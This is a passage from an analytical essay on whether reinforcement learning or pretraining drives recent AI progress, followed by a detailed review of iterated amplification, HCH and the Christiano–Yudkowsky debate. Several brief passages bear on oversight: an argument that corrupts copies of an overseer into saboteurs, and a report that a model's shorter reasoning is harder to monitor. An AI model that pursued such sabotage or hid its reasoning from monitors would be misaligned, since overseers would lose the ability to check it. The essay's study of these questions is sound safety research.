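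Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information makes models' abilities narrower. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, which is why GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from models that owe more of their progress to reinforcement learning. If he is right, a high score in mathematics or coding is now weaker evidence of a model's abilities in other subjects than it was in 2023.

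One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the information argument doesn't explain the slope on the o1 chart. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute, P = a + b · log C, and reinforcement learning needs k times as much compute for the same effect. Then

P = a + b · log(C / k) = (a − b · log k) + b · log C

A constant inefficiency, however large, moves the whole line down but leaves its slope at b, so it can't halve the return on each further tenfold step. An inefficiency can do that only if it gets worse as training goes on.

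Ord accepted the point, and he and the commenter suggested how this could happen. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Later steps therefore used more compute, and total compute grew with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then gives only ten times the steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter concluded that developers could recover some of the efficiency by controlling the length of answers. He also thought that models were overfitting to a limited stock of problems, which companies can correct by buying more and better ones.

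He guessed that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, where Ord had said a million times. If the two start with equal compute, even a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by about 500. That would take four and a half years if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, while Ord's figure would take nine and a half. Both estimates imply slower progress from reinforcement learning than in 2025, but only Ord's puts the next big jump out of reach for the foreseeable future.

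### Whether extra thinking could have replaced the training

Ord's exchange rate assumes that training and longer thinking can substitute for each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that they can't. Beyond some level, longer thinking adds little to a given model's performance, and he argued that training raises that level. He said Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as some earlier version of itself. By Ord's rule, the earlier version should match Grok 4 when given 100 times the inference compute, which Kokotajlo plainly doubted.

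Ord agreed about the unlocking, but replied that a developer who has paid for the training must still pay for the long answers before anyone sees the benefit. Epoch AI similarly accepts that more inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have solved before. These tasks tend to need many steps, so they are expensive to run. The exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 therefore holds at most over the range in which extra thinking still helps, and it isn't evidence that the developer had a better alternative to the training.

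Ord and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether customers would pay for more inference. Ord noted that many people spend about a dollar a day on AI. If the next big improvement needed a thousand times more inference, the same use would cost a thousand dollars a day, and he doubted that most consumers would pay much more than ten. Kokotajlo answered that people will pay more for a model that can finish longer and harder tasks, because that work is more valuable. Ord thought this plausible for some industrial uses, such as coding, but doubted that prices could rise a hundredfold even there.

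Epoch AI adds that a high price may not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a little over fivefold per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first solves it would cost $500 two years later.

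Epoch AI acknowledges that some of that fall may be an illusion, because small models that learn by imitating larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. The trend also describes the cost of a fixed ability, whereas Ord is mostly concerned with the newest one. If the best models need ten times more inference each year while the cost of a given ability falls tenfold, the price of using the best model stays the same. Ord said much the same in the discussion of his argument: he expected companies to increase inference about as fast as efficiency allowed.

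Costs are falling partly because developers can distil a strong model's long reasoning into a smaller model, which bears on Dai's question. If longer thinking produces much of today's gain, and training can then make that gain cheap, two ingredients of iterated amplification already work to some degree. This doesn't yet show that a developer can repeat the cycle without a checker.

### Whether better training tasks will cause a jump

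Epoch AI's hope for a steeper curve rests partly on better training environments. Some people expected much more from them in 2025. They argued that companies had scaled up compute but were training on poor tasks, so good tasks would bring a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this in its *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

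He argues from the trend in AI progress. Companies were already buying better environments in 2024 and 2025, and some of the progress in those years came from this. AI has advanced at a fairly steady pace because researchers keep finding improvements, many of which feel enormous to the people who make them. The next improvement therefore helps continue the trend rather than adding extra progress on top of it. If companies have only recently turned to environments, they have taken the effort from other work that was probably nearly as useful.

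Greenblatt does think environments matter, and spending on them could be large. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. He guesses that training on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in compute, so spending a similar amount on building the task is reasonable. He expects models to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones themselves, so the effect of this automation would be gradual.

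This is a convincing reply to people who expected a leap, though it depends on the trend continuing. It gives little evidence about which input matters most, because the trend could be steady whether most of the progress came from reinforcement learning, from pretraining, or from each in turn. Greenblatt acknowledged that scaling up reinforcement learning had probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above the trend.

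### Larger base models in 2026

Progress at Anthropic rose above its earlier trend in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company at first offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index and compares the rate of improvement before and after a chosen point. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the point chosen. The range is wide because the trend is based on only a few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos well.

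Anthropic says almost nothing about where the improvement came from. It describes pretraining on public, private and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It attributes the gains it can identify to human research rather than AI assistance, and withholds the details as sensitive. That research could have improved either pretraining or post-training.

Outsiders have mostly concluded that pretraining played a large part in Mythos's advance. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of best guesses, estimates that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ operations and that larger or better pretraining drove much of the advance. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* links the model's fewer invented facts, and its much higher scores on tests of recall, to a big new base model. This is reasonable evidence, because a model learns most of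 its facts in pretraining, and training against a checker for mathematics or code adds few. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at perhaps 10 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4 at 3 trillion, based on the model size that would suit the chips on which Anthropic probably runs each of them.

*Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend line. This is a further clue that Mythos's gain came from pretraining. If Anthropic had found a much better way to do reinforcement learning, one might expect Opus 4.7 to benefit as well, whereas a larger base model would help only Mythos. But Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 too early to use a new method. The same analysis points out that 10²⁷ operations is about what one would expect from the long-run growth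 of training compute, so even if the estimate is right, the amount of compute doesn't explain why Mythos stood so far above the line.

Nesov estimated the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its price. In April 2026 it cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, close to the $5 and $25 that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7. He inferred that the two models were similar in size, and that GPT-5.5 was about as large as GPT-4.5 and perhaps built on the same pretraining run. He thought OpenAI had lacked enough suitable hardware to do heavy reinforcement learning on so large a model until late 2025. If he is right, much the same base model that disappointed users as GPT-4.5 became a flagship once OpenAI could add that training.

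Nesov doesn't think pretraining is enough. He takes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign that RLVR can produce superhuman skill in the narrow areas where developers apply it, even on a base model no larger than DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining gives shallower ability across far more subjects. Developers have to build RLVR tasks largely by hand, one area at a time, and he expected that general AI would need some way to make reinforcement learning as broad as pretraining. This resembles Ord's point about narrowness, but Nesov emphasizes the work of building tasks more than the number of bits in a reward.

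OpenAI has given a little more credit to pretraining in public. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model it released in September 2026, describes "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The announcement doesn't rank these stages, and a company launching a model has reasons to praise all of them. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices Nesov had used in April as an example of what OpenAI might charge for a model as large as Mythos. The match suggests that Astra may be about that large, but prices also depend on hardware costs, demand and the company's desired margin, and OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size.

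Neither company has published how the training compute for GPT-5.5, Mythos or Astra divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can therefore only infer that the companies have returned to larger base models. That inference is well supported for Mythos and weaker for the two OpenAI models, and nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of the improvement came from the larger base models.

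Astra complicates Ord's account of longer thinking. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. OpenAI also says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, and gives this as one reason the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Ability rose while the visible work shrank, the opposite of what happened with Sonnet 3.7. A larger base model could do this by accomplishing more with each token. Epoch AI had noted in February that models were quickly getting better at problems they must answer without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning did not seem to be the cause. But a developer can also train a model to be concise, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, and both factors may have contributed to Astra's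 shorter answers.

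## The view that iterated amplification could reach high capability

Developers already use long, compute-intensive reasoning to train models that need less compute. Iterated amplification is a proposal to repeat this step many times, and on questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), then working at OpenAI, described a full training method and tried it on small problems. They were motivated by a shortage of training signals. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but neither can reliably judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and building one to find out takes about ten years.

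Proponents argue that iterated amplification could reach high capability if several copies of a model working together keep outperforming a single copy. Each round trains the model on the group's better answers, so the model keeps improving as long as the group keeps its advantage. Most of the disagreement is about how long that advantage would last.

### One round of the loop

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano gives a very small example. A question-answering model can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then compares the two amounts, which the model had not done, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

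After distillation on enough such examples, the model can compare two solubilities straight away. Someone working on a harder question, such as how to mix a liquid dense enough to float an egg, can then get the comparison by asking a single sub-question and spend the remaining time on the rest of the problem.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for the most direct form of iterated amplification, in which the model imitates a person it has helped. As the model improves, it gives the person better help, so the behavior it imitates also improves.

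The human doesn't have to take part every time. Christiano and colleagues call the overseer H and the model X, and they ran four processes at once:

1. H answers a sample of questions by putting a fixed number of sub-questions to X and combining the replies. The system records each sub-question, each reply and the final answer.
2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and what H would conclude.
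3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X still answering the sub-questions, produces answers to many more questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The trained X contains no tree of sub-questions. Each round splits questions only one level deep, and X may reach an answer by a completely different route from H's.

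Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned board games in a similar way, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how H splits questions and combines the replies. For the transit system, that includes value judgments, such as how to weigh a cheaper ticket against a longer walk to the stop. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn these judgments along with the skill.

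### HCH, the limit of the process

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in 2016, describes what the loop would approach if everything went perfectly. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Behind the machine there is in effect another Hugh with another machine, and so on without end. If H(Q; B) is the answer a person gives to question Q when he can consult B, then

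HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so this is a condition that HCH must satisfy and not yet a recipe for computing it. A commenter on the essay, cousin_it, pointed out that many different things might satisfy the condition, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passes a question straight to the machine and repeats whatever comes back, "yes" satisfies the equation and so does "no". Building the tree from the bottom avoids this problem:

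HCH₀(Q) = H(Q; no help)
HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; HCHₙ)

If each person asks three questions, HCH₅ contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 people, and HCH₂₀ contains about 5.2 billion. The scheme would get its power from this growth. In the ideal case, each round of training adds one level to the tree, so twenty rounds would give a single model the judgment of an organization of billions of people.

Nobody could run HCH, but it is useful for finding the limits of iterated amplification. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to something very like HCH. This turns Dai's suspicion about human reasoning into a specific question about what a very large number of people could do if each had only a short time and could communicate only through questions and answers.

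### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems from computer science. For each, X received data, such as a map of connections, and had to answer questions about it. The researchers wrote a program to act as H. The last column of the table shows how many times they used this program during training.

| Problem | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
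| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items, repeated up to 63 times? | Find where half the shuffles take it, then apply the same number again, plus one if needed | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that refer to one another? | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
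| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step of the route, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label, ask about that point | 20,000 |

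The shuffle problem shows how X's skill builds up. To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, H asks X where it goes after 20, then where that result goes after another 20. X can answer both questions once it has learned to do 20 shuffles, which it learns the same way, from two questions about 10. H can work out two or three shuffles without X's help, so the learning has a sound starting point.

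X learned all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues compared it with a model trained on the true answers, and amplification took at worst modestly more training steps. It needed about twice the computation per question, because the system had to produce the answers as well as learn from them. The aim was to match ordinary training with less information, and on these tasks amplification nearly did. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, because H′ only had to learn how to split a question and combine the replies.

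This is good evidence that the loop can be stable, because a model learning from its own earlier answers could easily have drifted into nonsense, and this one did not. The experiments are much weaker evidence about real questions, for reasons mostly given by Christiano and colleagues themselves. Their H was a program with a correct method for every problem, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split interesting tasks. H also got the correct reply whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as where one shuffle sends one item. The loop never used the true answer to a full question, but it was built on true facts and valid steps, which a person dividing up a question about economic policy isn't guaranteed to have.

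The choice of problems also made distillation easier. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that each problem has a direct solution, which the researchers pretended not to know, and that piecing the answer together from small steps takes exponentially more work. X could therefore replace the growing tree with a short method. For a question with no short method, a network of fixed size would have to approximate the tree's answer or spend longer thinking, and at some depth it would stop keeping up with the tree.

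The training set must also include every kind of sub-question that H might ask, as well as the questions that people care about. The researchers could choose a suitable mixture in advance for their experiments, but they write that the designer would have to construct it in a realistic setting.

### Whether a little help in each round is enough

OpenAI assumes that the person in the loop can divide any piece of the task into clearly smaller parts and can do the smallest parts himself. To defend a computer network, he might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. One of the smallest parts would be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

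Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a problem this way can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They argue that this inefficiency doesn't matter as long as collaboration helps at all. If ten copies of the model together do 10 percent better than one, the group's answers are worth learning from. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work. They also avoid office politics, because each is trained only to solve the problem it receives. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite facing these problems.

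This argument is convincing for the next round but less so for the hundredth. A steady gain of 10 percent a round compounds to more than tenfold after 25 rounds. If distillation loses 5 percent each time, the net gain is still 4.5 percent a round. But if the gain halves each round, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the model never gets more than about 21 percent better than at the start, even with perfect distillation and even though every round helps, as the argument requires. The loop can reach high capability only if the gains don't shrink too fast. Comparing human teams with individuals can't establish that, because nobody has trained a person to match a team and then built a new team from copies of that person.

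### How errors spread

A large tree also gives mistakes many places to enter. Take the tree of 364 people, replace each person with a call to a model, and suppose that each call is right 99 percent of the time and that the final answer needs all of them. The chance that everything goes right is

0.99³⁶⁴ ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 percent. Reasoners that are nearly always right make a tree that is nearly always wrong.

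Voting can repair this. Suppose that five copies make each call and the majority answer goes forward. A call now fails only if at least three of the five are wrong, which has probability

10 · 0.01³ · 0.99² + 5 · 0.01⁴ · 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

The whole tree then succeeds with probability (1 − 0.00000985)³⁶⁴, or about 99.6 percent. This takes 1,820 calls instead of the 364 needed with one copy per call, a small increase in computation relative to the gain, since success goes from very unlikely to almost certain.

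The calculation assumes that the five copies make mistakes independently, but copies of one model learned from the same text and tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Suppose that in one call out of a thousand all five copies make the same mistake, while the other errors stay independent. The tree's chance of success falls from 99.6 to about 69 percent, and a hundred votes per call would hardly raise it. If the copies always fail together, voting doesn't help and the chance is 2.6 percent again.

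The trained loop passes errors along much as the full tree would, even though it doesn't run the whole tree, because the answers from one round become the training data for the next. In the shuffle task, Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the group it imitated. The group was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below, because it needed several correct replies from X. These losses stayed small enough for the method to work over the few levels the task required, perhaps partly because the researchers made the problems larger only when X could predict at least 85 percent of the group's answers. H could also return a question mark when the replies contradicted each other, which kept some mistakes from turning into confident answers.

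Christiano was aware that copies can fail together. In *Universality and security amplification* he considers a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies of that person just produces ten saboteurs. His remedy is to cut the input into pieces so simple that no copy ever sees the whole argument. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

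where μ(Q) is the probability that a person trying to pick questions at random would come up with Q. "When did this event happen?" might come up while someone is investigating the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. It can arise in many ways, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than either of the questions it came from. If splitting always makes questions simpler in this sense, everything eventually reaches a level that people can test. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain nothing able to corrupt a careful overseer, and fairly unsafe at 10³⁰. He was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one, but the idea doesn't depend on its details. It reduces shared errors by keeping each copy's job simple, and that costs the group some of its abilities.

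### A threshold for the starting reasoner

Splitting a task into parts can damage some abilities, such as translation, an example Christiano credits to Dai. A bilingual person learns French from thousands of sentences and can use that knowledge without being able to write it down as rules. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. With enough splitting, the group of translators might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

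Christiano was willing to lose skills like this if what remained was universal, meaning that enough copies could still form an arbitrarily smart group. Similarly, a computer with a few simple instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time, but if it has too few, there are programs it can never run, however fast it is. J. S. Hall had looked for a similar threshold in learning machines, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and also called it universality. Christiano's version applies to a group whose members need not improve individually.

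Even here, Christiano made an exception to "arbitrarily smart." He granted that the group would never solve some problems because it lacked knowledge or expertise, including problems that individual people can solve. He thought this might be acceptable if the group was good at using outside information, such as a dictionary or an expert. He therefore accepted part of Dai's third diagnosis from the beginning.

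If people are universal, some set of questions must be enough to build the rest, since the set could in principle include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. Christiano hoped for a much smaller set. With a table of human answers to those questions, a machine could produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning by looking up answers enough times. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 percent chance that it would use a core of reasoning that researchers understood, rather than a messy one learned from people.

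*Capability amplification* describes Christiano's own hardest test of the idea, which is whether a tree of people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus could write a very good textbook introduction to general relativity. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory. The group would then need an understanding that no member has, and individual members would still have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem and didn't claim to have solved it. He thought the most interesting obstacle to amplification was an idea slightly too complicated for any single copy of the agent to understand.

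So the threshold is a conjecture. Large organisations are some evidence for it, since they produce work that no member could produce alone. But their members keep learning for years and can study a difficult idea until they understand it. No member of the tree does that, although the training loop partly makes up for it, since X can learn in one round what its next group will need.

### Why a model trained on text looked like a good start

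In 2018, X began with random weights and used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. Christiano and colleagues thought that imitating H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Pretraining later produced such models, and they looked well suited to iterated amplification. A base model can already answer many simple questions, so the loop can skip the stage in which H receives gibberish. Its training text contains many examples of people dividing up problems, in project plans, worked proofs and repair manuals. Predicting what a person would write next is also very close to what H′ has to do.

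In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano had already defined a version of the tree based on a prediction algorithm P, in which HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. A language model could serve as P. But Christiano noted that HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and he suspected it would probably be less capable. He had more hope for a variant in which a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the outputs that a person, with help from the same kind of system, would rate most highly. He guessed that this variant could probably match its underlying algorithm, but he gave no argument for either guess.

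That preference matters for Dai's question because his doubt about models trained on human text applies most directly to a system that only imitates what a person with helpers would say. A system that searches for answers its overseer would approve might find some that no person would have thought of, if the overseer can recognise them. Christiano and colleagues also expected that in many important applications the amplified overseer would supply a reward instead of an answer to copy. Their scheme can therefore use reinforcement learning, with the overseer's judgment replacing RLVR's checker.

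### How capable the result was supposed to be

Christiano's formal goal in *Capability amplification* covers only a class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies within the class connects them and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from one that does nothing. Even that extraordinary result would leave the model no better than the best policy in the class.

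Christiano described the goal in much the same way years later. Another writer's summary of his agenda said that the process would continue until it produced the strongest possible AI, or the strongest that anyone would ever attain. Christiano commented that this overstated the goal. He suggested saying that the process would produce the best AI that developers could train with the available data, computation and existing kinds of machine learning. Developers could then use amplification without falling behind competitors in capability, which mattered to him because he wanted it as a way to build safe systems.

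One commenter on *Capability amplification* thought a human thinking for a long time could probably reach performance that is superhuman by current standards, but added that amplification requires more, because the thinking has to fit a particular structure. OpenAI said only that the idea could prove to be a scalable approach to safety and that it was in its very early stages.

Christiano was therefore promising less than the arbitrary capability that Dai doubts. Matching other methods is still demanding, and it has become harder since 2018. Training against proofs and software tests is now a very strong alternative in mathematics and code, and an amplified model would have to match its results.

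## The view that amplification stops short

Critics of iterated amplification can accept that several copies of a model outperform one and still doubt that the advantage lasts. Their reasons fit the three diagnoses Dai offered. The copies may reason poorly, human reasoning may not work when split into small tasks, or the copies may run out of facts to reason from.

### What language models lack

Someone who works on a problem for a month gets a feel from failed attempts for what will fail next time, even if they couldn't explain it. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so until the next round of distillation, each copy carries forward only the text it has read and written, and any hunch left out of that text is lost. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a sceptical forecast of AI progress, compared language models to a genius who can't form new memories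 or stay on task, and would therefore be almost useless. The commenter thought the language model itself was already good enough for human-level AI, but needed something like the other systems in a brain.

One respondent to Dai emphasised that a reasoner searching a large space of possible solutions needs some sense of which paths are worth following. The internet has enough checkable mathematics and code to give models this sense within the human range, and training can stretch it somewhat, but the respondent expected this to have limits. A comment on *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* makes a similar point with AlphaGo Zero, which learned its own heuristics by playing itself many times. Go takes little compute to simulate, but most problems people care about can't be simulated, so exploring them is slower and more expensive.

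Ruthenis thinks the weak point is recognising good ideas. He argues that language models produce some good ideas but pick them out no more often than chance, and that a user who steers the conversation supplies the missing judgment without noticing. This would be very bad for amplification, where the judges are other copies of the model. Suppose 5 of every 100 ideas are good. If a judge passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones, 32 percent of the ideas that pass are good, and a second, independent judge of the same quality raises that to 81 percent. If each judge passes 60 percent of the good ideas and 40 percent of the bad ones, one round raises the share only from 5 to 7 percent. Judges who choose at random leave it at 5 percent, however many there are.

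Later evidence weakens part of Ruthenis's case. He wrote in early 2025 that language models were still as terrible at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Ruthenis had in mind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Ruthenis's objection that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work is still fair, but an increase of at least sixteenfold is hard to explain if models have made no progress.

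Ruthenis also made an exception for mathematics, writing that if AI solved it, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That score alone doesn't meet his condition, because he had expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and didn't think the benchmark especially difficult. The score also doesn't test his claim about recognising good ideas where no checker exists, the part that matters most for amplification.

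Another problem with learning to reason from text is that many different ways of thinking could have produced the same words. For example, Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, by building systems with one desirable property each, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no parts that correspond to those steps. A model trained on the finished text could learn to reproduce the method without learning how to discover a new one.

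Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) makes the related point that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like a particular master that a scholar can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. A model that imitated a person perfectly would therefore need all of that person's abilities and more, but amplification is supposed to start from something weaker. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place", which amplification would have to cope with.

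These are all problems with current models, and developers may fix them. RLVR already trains models on reasoning that no person wrote down. One person who replied to Dai thought language models definitely had a fixable deficiency, but that other limits would remain after it was fixed.

### Ideas too big for a day's work

A better model won't help if the human procedure it copies has a ceiling. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with an imaginary Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to go straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network for 200 more steps, and trains again. If the original network stops improving at some point, repeating this training only reaches the same plateau faster. Amplification has no external signal like the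 wins and losses that the rules of Go provided to AlphaGo, so Yudkowsky concluded that it works only if the initial reasoner could become very smart given unlimited time.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time.

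In Yudkowsky's hardest example, people each live for one day, know arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. In a network with a million weights, a table of how each pair of weights jointly affects the error has a trillion entries. The method uses information from this table without writing it out. He chose this method because it has no everyday metaphor, whereas a second derivative can at least be compared to acceleration. He didn't see how anyone could use the idea in a design without really understanding calculus.

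Yudkowsky thought the group might never find the method. Or its members might follow instructions for some larger program that none of them understood, like the man in John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The real thinking would then happen in the program, and the members' good intentions wouldn't make it safe, because they couldn't tell what it was doing. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things, but he wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for a day, would ever invent the wheel.

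A commenter on Yudkowsky's post tried to work out how much time each person needs, using the problem of how to upload a human mind to a computer. The commenter thought this would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each and one after another, really couldn't do the same. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. This doubt is about how the time is divided, since 10 million times ten minutes is about 190 years, nearly 10,000 times as long as a week.

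Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from a research organisation that worked on dividing up reasoning, gives a formula for a chain of three such workers:

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the problem, the number is how many calls remain, and the last item is the previous worker's partial answer. The innermost call runs first. Each worker can leave notes for the next, provided there is time to write and read them.

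That condition is the commenter's worry. If a worker has time T and needs time s to catch up on what others have found, the share left for new work is

1 − s/T

The commenter guessed that a scientist with a week could absorb decades or centuries of the tree's earlier work in a day or two. Two days of reading would leave 71 percent of the week for new work. A scientist with only ten minutes would have no time left unless the notes were very short. Catch-up time also tends to grow as the project accumulates results, so even a week might eventually be too short.

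Christiano replied that no one person has to hold all the knowledge. Two workers can each represent a different condition that a theory must satisfy, while others refer to "whatever satisfies both". He argued that anything people can formalise can be distributed in this way, and that intuition only gets them to the conclusion faster. For flashes of insight, he suggested searching through very many candidate solutions and having the group judge them. The group then has to recognise the idea instead of coming up with it, but must also be secure against a candidate that happens to fool its judges.

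Another commenter pointed out that some searches don't divide into independent parts. In a game of Go, discovering a threat in one line of play may change how a player sees every other line, but workers in a tree pass messages only up and down. Christiano answered that a worker can repeat the whole calculation for another branch whenever its result is needed. This would be extremely wasteful, but he said the group's process need not be efficient, since distillation replaces most of it with a trained model. The final system has much less room for inefficiency, and Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown compared with other AI projects almost hopeless.

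The argument about notes is a good reason to doubt a tree of workers who each have ten minutes, but a much weaker reason to doubt one whose workers each have a week. It doesn't establish how much time a given subject requires. In his summary of the debate, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, and hoped that experiments would show whether they can.

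### Ramanujan's intuition

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) tested the idea against a mathematician whose thinking was unusually hard to break into steps. A friend once read Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved every such puzzle. When asked how, he said he had known the answer was a continued fraction and had asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

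The puzzle amounts to

x² = n(n + 1) / 2, or (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

The continued fraction of √2 gives its best rational approximations, including 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. Each of these four has the form (2n + 1)/(2x). The last gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range.

A tree of people who knew only arithmetic could get this answer by trying all 451 streets. They could also check Ramanujan's general solution once they had it. Zhu accepted that explicit verbal reasoning is enough to check such results, since later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's nearly 3,900. But he doubted that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results, and he knew of no later mathematician with the same style.

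Zhu was responding to Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*, which asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. The paper calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. To meet this definition, HCH would have to know everything a simpler, Ramanujan-like theorem prover knew.

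One reply to Zhu was that Ramanujan probably thought at least somewhat like other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate Fields Medalists should be able to imitate him. This helps if each copy starts with a great mathematician's intuition, but not if a group has to build up an intuition that none of its members has.

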